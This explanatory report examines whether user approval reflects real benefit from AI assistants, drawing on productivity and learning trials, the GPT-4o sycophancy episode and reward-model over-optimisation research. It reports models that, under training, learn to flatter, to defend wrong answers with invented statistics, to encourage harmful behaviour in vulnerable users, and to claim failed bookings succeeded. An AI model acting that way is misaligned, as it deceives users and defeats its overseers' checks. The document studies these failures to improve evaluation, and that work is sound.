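Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer. Before the study, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39 per cent and machine-learning researchers 38 per cent.

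Both sides of this comparison come from the programmers, who recorded their time on each task and estimated AI's overall effect at the end. The recorded times are more trustworthy because each covers a single task, the tasks were divided at random into two comparable sets, and the researchers could check some of the times against screen recordings.

Going by the trial's average, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it. A programmer who believed that AI had cut the time by 20 per cent would have to think that the task would have taken 149 minutes without it. These programmers were fairly good at judging which tasks would be long, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged how much difference AI made.

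The programmers were also free to ignore AI on any task, so one who noticed the delay could have avoided it. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the code that Cursor generated, and one reported wasting at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before starting again without it. Yet 69 per cent kept using Cursor after the study.

The programmers may have kept using AI partly because they wrongly believed it made them faster, but some also said that working with it took less effort. Someone can reasonably prefer an easy two hours to a hard hour and forty minutes. A developer of these tools would be wrong to treat continued use as proof of faster work, but the users weren't necessarily making a mistake.

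### What newer tools changed

Those results apply to the tools of early 2025. METR began a larger trial that August, when more programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can do much of a task on their own. METR (2026) reports results from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks.

| Programmers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
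| Second trial, returning (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both results from the second trial are consistent with AI having made no difference. METR also considers the data unreliable, mainly because some programmers declined to take part rather than do half of their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

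A programmer might have ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, four would take 50 minutes and the other six would take 110, reducing her total from 1,000 minutes to 860, a saving of 14 per cent. But if she keeps the four faster tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find that AI makes her 10 per cent slower. An experiment to test whether a tool helps can thus leave out the people who approve of it most strongly.

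METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Participants found it hard to report their time when they did other work while an agent was running. METR thinks AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

The slowdown therefore no longer describes current AI tools. The programmers' misjudgement of AI's effect on their speed may be a more lasting result, although it comes from only 16 people. METR (2025) called it a much more robust finding than the slowdown itself. That seems right, because a better tool can save people time without making them better at estimating how much.

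More recent claims of large gains lack this kind of check. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early that year, and the median respondent reported a threefold increase in speed. When asked about the value of their work, respondents reported median gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people take on extra tasks when AI makes those tasks quick. A researcher may build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon instead of two weeks, but gain little if the project hardly needed one.

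The survey did not measure anyone's output, but METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public work by only two of them, and is confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. They may be better at estimating, or they may have let that trial's result influence their answers too much.

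### Students who thought they had learned as much

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether practising with AI helps pupils do mathematics without it. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a secondary school in Turkey took part. In each of four sessions, a teacher went over a topic, then the pupils practised and took an exam on similar problems without help. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

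Some classes practised with only textbooks and notes. Others used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which had instructions to give hints instead of answers. The table compares both AI groups with the pupils who had no AI. Its last row comes from pupil surveys reported in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026).

| | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
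|---|---|---|
| Practice grades, with AI | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Exam grades, without AI | 17% lower | No clear difference |
| What pupils believed | They had learned as much | They had done better |

Pupils overestimated how much AI had helped them, but their beliefs were closer to the exam results than the practice grades were, which made both versions look like a great success. Those who used GPT Base learned less than pupils without AI but thought they had learned as much, while those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than pupils without AI, when they had done about the same.

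A school that relied on its pupils' beliefs to choose between the two versions would correctly pick GPT Tutor. If it relied on the same beliefs to decide whether to use AI at all, it would wrongly conclude that GPT Base was harmless and that GPT Tutor was better than no AI. Surveys can therefore identify the better of two versions of an assistant even when both groups of users overrate the help they got.

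The researchers blame the lower exam grades on pupils using GPT Base as a crutch, because most of them asked it for the answer. But according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, GPT Base used a wrong method on 42 per cent of the problems and made arithmetical errors on 8 per cent. The researchers had given GPT Tutor the correct solutions, so the two versions differed in accuracy as well as in how much of the solution they revealed. Pupils using GPT Base may have learned less because they did not work through the problems themselves, because they copied wrong methods, or both. Testing a third version that gave full and correct answers would help separate these explanations.

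### A trial in which learning and enjoyment both rose

A later trial, with older students and a different task, had a better result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 American undergraduates spend up to 35 minutes learning about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and writing an essay on it. Half of the groups, chosen at random, could use AI and had a ChatGPT account open. All the students then took a test without AI. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, again without AI.

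Students who could use AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher on the first test and 5.1 points higher a week later. They also rated their enjoyment of the task 13 per cent higher. Contractor and Reyes suggest that enjoyment may have helped students learn, but their trial did not vary enjoyment separately.

Students also estimated how much AI had changed their score on the second test, or would have changed it. Those allowed to use AI estimated a gain of 3.8 points, close to the actual 5.1. Those not allowed to use it guessed they would have gained 25.2 points. Experience with AI apparently corrected an exaggerated idea of its benefits, though it hadn't done so for METR's programmers.

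The students' average estimate of how much AI had helped them may have been accurate by luck. They judged their own performance poorly, estimating that they had got about 37 per cent of the questions right when the average was 51 per cent. They also thought that AI had raised other students' scores by 10.6 points, twice the true figure. And an average can be accurate when few of the individual guesses are. Many of the students said AI had made no difference to them, and others said it had made a large one.

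Whether students liked AI also didn't show which of them learned and which had it do their work. Among AI users, 88 per cent called it helpful. From their chat logs, Contractor and Reyes classed 49 per cent of users as mainly working with AI, for instance by asking it to explain concepts, and 32 per cent as mainly having it do the task. Even if everyone who found it unhelpful was in the second group, most of that group would still have called it helpful.

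For that group, AI raised the quality of the first essay by 0.54 standard deviations, but the gain was gone by the second essay. These students could fairly call AI helpful with the first essay, but not with their writing skill. The students who worked with AI had a small gain in the second essay, though it could be due to chance. Because students chose how to use AI, the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as interest in the topic.

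This trial tested an ordinary chatbot, and a purpose-built tutor might do better or worse. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on such tutors, concludes that they can improve learning, depending on how the teaching is structured, how engaged the students are and how researchers measure the result. The review found much less evidence on whether students retain what they learn or can apply it elsewhere.

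Students may also be satisfied for good reasons that test scores don't measure. At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the economist Christian Rojas and two colleagues allowed AI in one class but not another for a semester. UMass Amherst reports that the class with AI was consistently more satisfied, but that AI had no measurable effect on exam scores or final grades. The students with AI also spent less time on homework and exam preparation. If they learned as much in fewer hours, their satisfaction reflected a real benefit.

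Whether they learned as much is uncertain. The study had only 57 students, as Rojas points out in *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*. If the classes were equal in size, the study had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting a statistically significant effect when the true effect was 0.27 standard deviations, the gain that Contractor and Reyes found. It was just as likely to miss a loss of that size.

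### When approval is a good guide

Approval is most likely to track benefit when users can soon check whether the response worked and bear the consequences if it didn't. A shopkeeper who asks for a spreadsheet formula to total the day's sales can check the total against her cash register that evening, and she loses money if it is wrong, so her thumbs-up is good evidence that the formula works.

The exam counted towards the Turkish pupils' grades, so they had reason to care how they did. But many couldn't tell whether GPT Base had used the right method, because they were still learning it. A pupil who copied a solution also couldn't know what she would have learned by working through the problem herself.

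METR's programmers seem to meet all three conditions, yet they were wrong about whether AI saved them time. Three-quarters of them said they read every line of code that AI wrote. Other programmers usually reviewed their work soon after they finished it, and they had to deal with their own mistakes in projects they had maintained for years.

Part of the answer is that the conditions have to hold for the particular benefit being judged. The programmers could check whether the code worked, so their approval may well have been a good guide to its quality, but they couldn't observe how long the same task would have taken without AI. METR also paid them by the hour, so working slowly was less of a drawback for them than usual.

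This suggests a further condition, that users can tell what would have happened without the assistant. Having much of the information for that comparison may not be enough. The programmers each did about 15 tasks, some with AI and some without, and recorded how long each one took, but the tasks varied so much in difficulty that nobody could easily see the pattern without calculating it.

The students in Contractor and Reyes's study are an exception in the other direction. Their average estimate of AI's effect on a test they took a week later was nearly right, even though they could not know how they would have done without AI. The conditions are therefore a rough guide to where approval needs checking, and they come from a handful of studies that differ in many other ways.

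Evaluators should ask users about things they can know. A programmer can say whether the code ran, whether she had to rewrite it and whether the work felt easier. To find out whether the assistant saved her time, evaluators should randomise its use and record how long the work takes.

### Health advice

Health questions usually fail the first condition, because few people can check a diagnosis. A longer or more confident explanation may reassure a user without helping her tell whether it is correct. Her approval after she recovers is also weak evidence that the advice helped, because most minor illnesses clear up whatever advice people receive.

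Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant about a sore throat, and 50 of them need treatment. One assistant tells everyone to rest at home. Another correctly sends 40 of the 50 to a doctor, but also sends 100 people who would have recovered anyway. A week later, each assistant's developer asks users whether the advice was good. Assume that the people whose illness an assistant missed are dissatisfied, along with half of those who went to the doctor unnecessarily.

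| | Tells everyone to rest | Sends some to a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cases it catches | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Dissatisfied because it missed their illness | 50 | 10 |
| Dissatisfied because of a needless visit | 0 | 50 |
| Satisfied users | 95% | 94% |

The assistant that never recognises a serious illness gets slightly better ratings. Its users learn the outcome within a week and bear the consequences themselves, but 950 of them credit it with a recovery that would have happened anyway. Asking more users wouldn't fix this, so the developer would need to look separately at the people who turn out to be seriously ill.

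Satisfaction can also differ from trust. In *Effectiveness and students’ perception of tutor-guided AI navigation in undergraduate medical education*, medical students in Sri Lanka who learned with AI and a human tutor rated their satisfaction at 3.91 on average, apparently out of 5, but their trust in the AI's accuracy at only 3.27. Unlike these students, patients at home have no medical training and no tutor to discuss the AI's answers with, so they might trust a pleasant answer more readily.

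An evaluator can safely measure how well people decide with written cases for which doctors have agreed on the right course of action. Participants would read a case, consult an assistant or their usual sources, and say what they would do, how confident they were and how much they liked the help. To test the effect of length, the evaluator could give half of the assistant users a longer version of the same answer, with no new information. If the longer version made people more confident without improving their decisions, the developer could not treat that confidence as a sign of better advice.

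## Training on user approval

The last two sections used approval to judge existing assistants. Developers also train assistants to win approval, which can weaken the connection between approval and quality. Training favors responses that score well, including any that do so for reasons other than quality.

### How a useful proxy fails

Suppose an assistant that comments on business plans gives specific criticism and vague criticism 49 per cent of the time each, and gushing praise 2 per cent of the time. The true quality of these responses is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. A reward model that predicts users' approval scores them 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, because it overrates praise. The example is adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026).

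This reward model scores the assistant's ordinary responses accurately. When two responses are of different kinds, it scores the better one higher 92 per cent of the time. The table shows the results when the developer uses it for best-of-N sampling.

| Responses to choose from | Average predicted approval | Average true quality | Picks that are gushing praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 2% |
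| 4 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 8% |
| 16 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 28% |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 87% |

With four responses to choose from, the reward model mostly picks specific criticism over vague criticism, so quality improves. With a hundred, at least one response nearly always offers praise, and the reward model picks that instead. Predicted approval keeps rising as the number of responses grows, so a developer who tracked only that number would think quality was steadily improving.

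Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because it makes high-scoring responses more common. A reward model's flaws can also be hard to anticipate. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

### Measuring over-optimisation

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first measured it systematically for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge enough responses would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised an assistant against a smaller model and checked its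 responses with the gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*).

Here *d* measures how far the assistant's responses have moved from the original ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard statistical measure of difference. *α* sets how fast the score improves at first, and *β* sets how fast the losses build up. The score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then tested it with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, with the logarithm of *d* in place of the second *d*.

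Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because the assistant starts writing responses unlike any the reward model learned from, such as much longer ones. Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. If predicted scores were true quality plus equally variable random noise, a response scoring 2 points above average would typically be 1 point better than average, so optimisation would produce half the predicted improvement but never make responses worse.

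Larger reward models and more preference data both reduced the problem. A common safeguard, penalizing the assistant for moving away from its original version, worked no better than stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train an assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and correcting for length didn't eliminate it. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a theory in which the largest improvement optimisation can achieve grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise that limit by only about 41 per cent.

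The results of their experiments, which used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, fitted this formula closely. An ordinary logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward models. Under either formula, each extra label helps less than the one before. Aouad and colleagues also used a reward model in place of people, and they selected from existing model responses instead of training an assistant.

These experiments all measure how well predicted approval matches the judgements it is meant to predict. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that those judgements may differ from what people really want, and their experiment could not measure any such difference. An assistant that learns to please people could raise both predicted and actual approval while helping them less.

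### How much weight approval gets

Developers rarely train on approval alone. Suppose a developer combines a primary signal, which reflects accuracy and helpfulness, with predicted thumbs ratings. Response A scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs. Response B is more flattering and scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the weight on thumbs is *w* and the rest goes to the primary signal, then

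score of A = 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.9 − 0.4*w*

score of B = 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*.

B scores higher than A when 0.7*w* is more than 0.3, or when *w* is above about 0.43. Training therefore favours the accurate response at a weight of 0.40 and the flattering one at 0.45. Across many prompts the change would be more gradual, because each pair of responses has its own threshold.

The threshold also depends on how widely each signal's scores are spread. If the primary signal scored the responses 0.45 and 0.30, half as far apart, B would win at any weight above 0.27. Readers therefore learn little about the influence of thumbs ratings if a developer tells them only that the ratings count for 30 per cent.

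Changes that are harmless individually can also be harmful together. Suppose the developer tests two new signals, each with a weight of 0.25, and both score the responses as predicted thumbs do. Adding either signal alone leaves A ahead, 0.80 to 0.675. With both, the primary signal's weight falls to 0.5 and B scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's explanation of its sycophantic GPT-4o update resembles this last case. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested individually, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

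Before release, the offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked fine, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

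OpenAI weighed the measurements against the testers' unease and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

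Users probably liked the new version, at least at first, and nothing in this account suggests that the A/B test gave a false result. The mistake was to treat users' approval as evidence that the update was good for them.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In the fuller account that followed, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised sycophancy tests, more attention to testers' impressions and, for some releases, an early trial with volunteers.

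OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it published neither the weights nor the test results. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal.

Other companies also train on users' reactions. According to Anthropic's training summary for Claude Opus 5, the training data can include chats that users have rated. Cursor learns from the edits users accept and reject, and Chai selected replies that kept people talking. Meta has published an experiment that varied the weight on approval and kept the other weights fixed.

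### Training on "love" reactions

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's assistant would put a heart on a message. Across ten versions of the assistant that had not been trained to win hearts, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in users' reactions.

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant. Training for all three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward model and 0.3 to a safety reward model, while the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Unlike in the worked example, each signal had its own set of prompts. The researchers randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each version.

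| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so a 28 per cent increase means about 280 more hearts per million messages. The researchers describe the helpfulness scores as falling by 4 and 16 per cent, but these percentages mean little because such scores have an arbitrary zero point. If the scores are calibrated, the fall of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the original version's answer roughly 56 per cent of the time.

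People often add a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The assistant therefore learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. When one user greeted it, it replied that it had been nice chatting. At a weight of 0.3, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

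Most of the other changes were in tone. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so training on it did little to reward accuracy.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the score that mattered eventually fell, but here users' actual hearts kept increasing at both weights, so counting them would not have revealed the problem. The researchers found it by reading responses and checking other scores. They did not measure whether users were better or worse off, and a more cheerful assistant may have helped some people.

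### Approving more wrong answers

Users who give an answer a heart may not be trying to judge whether it is right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied evaluators who were trying to do so, and who earned more for judging correctly. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. The researchers compared small language models, with about 7 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning.

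| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, from earlier evaluators' judgements | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, from LMArena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, from passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more correct than before. The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers, for instance by inventing statistics or picking quotations from the passage to fit. The models' programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on writing a few tests, which the faulty programs often passed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

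Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the answer was actually correct. These models did become more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. That supports the current practice of rewarding correct answers when a program can check them. The practice doesn't help with questions about a business plan or a quarrel, where nobody has a correct answer to check against. The evaluators might also have done better with more time or with today's better tools for checking answers.

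### Learning which users to flatter

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to test whether ratings affect a model's behavior when only a few users reward harmful responses. They repeatedly trained a small Llama 3 model on thumbs ratings from another language model playing the user. In one setting, users talked about problems such as being tempted to take drugs, and some gave a thumbs-up when the assistant encouraged the harmful behavior.

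When only 2 per cent of users were like this, the assistant learned to recognise them from cues in their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did so even though they were rare because an assistant gets the highest total reward by giving each kind of user the responses they reward. Their rarity also made the problem harder to find, since a random sample of 100 conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of including none of these users.

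In another setting, a booking failed and the user couldn't see the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues instructed some simulated users to reward bad advice, so their experiment can't show how many real people do. They also concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. But the high thumbs-up rates for potentially disempowering Claude conversations suggest that real users do sometimes approve of such responses, so developers shouldn't assume that averaging feedback over all users will protect the few who reward bad advice.

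### Asking after the outcome

One remedy is to ask for approval later, when users know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, but only the assistant can see which models have it. An assistant trained on ratings given right after the conversation learned to claim that unsuitable televisions had 8K. The researchers trained another version on ratings given after a language model had simulated the purchase and reported whether the television met the customer's need.

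Two hundred people then shopped with one assistant or the other. Benefit was −1 if the product a person bought lacked what they needed, 0 if they bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price they paid.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
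| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

On average, people who used the worse of the two assistants would have been better off buying nothing. But people rated the two almost equally before they learned the outcome, so a developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to choose the better one.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can help even if it is somewhat inaccurate. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes. But a consistently wrong simulation would still reward bad advice. If it assumed that every cheap laptop lasts ten years, the assistant would learn to recommend cheap laptops.

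The evidence comes from an easy case, in which the customer had a clear requirement and one fact settled whether the product met it. The ratings used in training came from a language model, and the outcomes in the study with people were part of a game. It is much harder to simulate whether a woman will be glad in a year that she ended a friendship, and the researchers accept that complicated situations will need better simulations.

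Waiting for real outcomes removes the need to simulate them, but it takes time and loses users who don't answer. People can also still misjudge outcomes in hindsight. METR's programmers still wrongly thought AI had saved them time after they finished the work, and people with sore throats may credit any advice with their recovery. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction is probably better than relying on satisfaction at the moment of use, but it has the same limits, and long-term satisfaction is still a proxy for benefit.

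### Limiting the weight of approval

Han and colleagues' results are the most direct evidence for a small weight. With a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the assistant gained about a third as many extra hearts and lost much less helpfulness, and the researchers saw no endless goodbyes. But a small weight doesn't correct the fault in the signal, and the side effects had already begun. The assistant said "bye" nearly three times as often as before and asked half as many follow-up questions.

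Finding the right weight takes a lot of compute and time. Each training run in that study used 256 advanced chips for one or two days and was followed by a test on real users. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) proposes a less demanding first step, which is to score samples from the current assistant with the old and new reward models and use the differences to forecast how its behaviour will change.

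For future work, Han and colleagues suggest replacing the weighted sum with a condition, so that predicted hearts count only when a response is already very helpful. A needless goodbye would then earn no reward, however much people liked it. Developers can also correct the labels before training, as Movva and colleagues did with LMArena's votes against refusals, but they can correct only the faults they have already found.

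### Measures that can block a release

A separate measure can catch problems that user approval misses, provided that the developer is willing to stop a release because of it. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers noticed that something was off, but the company gave their impressions less weight than the A/B test. The testers were right, but one case is weak evidence that testers usually are. A developer could check how often they are right by recording their verdicts before every release and later comparing them with what happened.

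Blocking measures also stop some good updates. If a developer has ten independent checks and each wrongly fails a good model 5 per cent of the time, a good model has a 40 per cent chance of failing at least one. A developer under pressure to release may then dismiss failures as false alarms. It is better to have a few checks for serious problems, with limits set in advance, as in the tests of benefit described earlier.

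The checks should also differ in what they miss. Suppose three LLM judges each overlook 20 per cent of flattering responses. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will overlook the same response less than 1 per cent of the time. If they make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data, the figure stays at 20 per cent. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that using different models doesn't guarantee different errors. A measure of what happened to users is more likely to have different faults from a rating, but it costs more to collect. Blocking measures should also stay out of training, because an assistant trained to pass a check may learn to exploit its flaws too.

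### Sycophancy tests and written principles

Testing a model for sycophancy takes much less work than following up with users. A developer can ask the same question with and without the user's opinion attached and see whether the answer changes. OpenAI had no such test in its release process, so adding one was an obvious improvement. But passing such a test is weak evidence that a model is safe. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the harmful assistants often scored no worse than the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing standard safety data into the training improved the scores but hardly changed the harmful behaviour in the drug-use setting.

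The public tests didn't contain the cues that set off the behaviour. A developer should also test the assistant on conversations like those it trained on, and look separately at how it responds to users who seem dependent or easily persuaded. The test should also include users who are right, or an assistant could pass by contradicting everyone.

Written principles help developers decide what to test, but they don't ensure that a model follows them. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Someone has to turn a principle into a test or a reward, which is again a proxy. Williams and colleagues had a language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, in one version by applying a list of principles. This often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from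 lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found over-optimisation even when the reward came from written criteria instead of people's approval. During training on medical questions, an assistant's score on a separate medical test peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 steps and then declined. Its score on the criteria it was trained on kept rising, to 72 per cent. A developer who replaces thumbs ratings with a list of principles still needs a separate test to know when to stop training.
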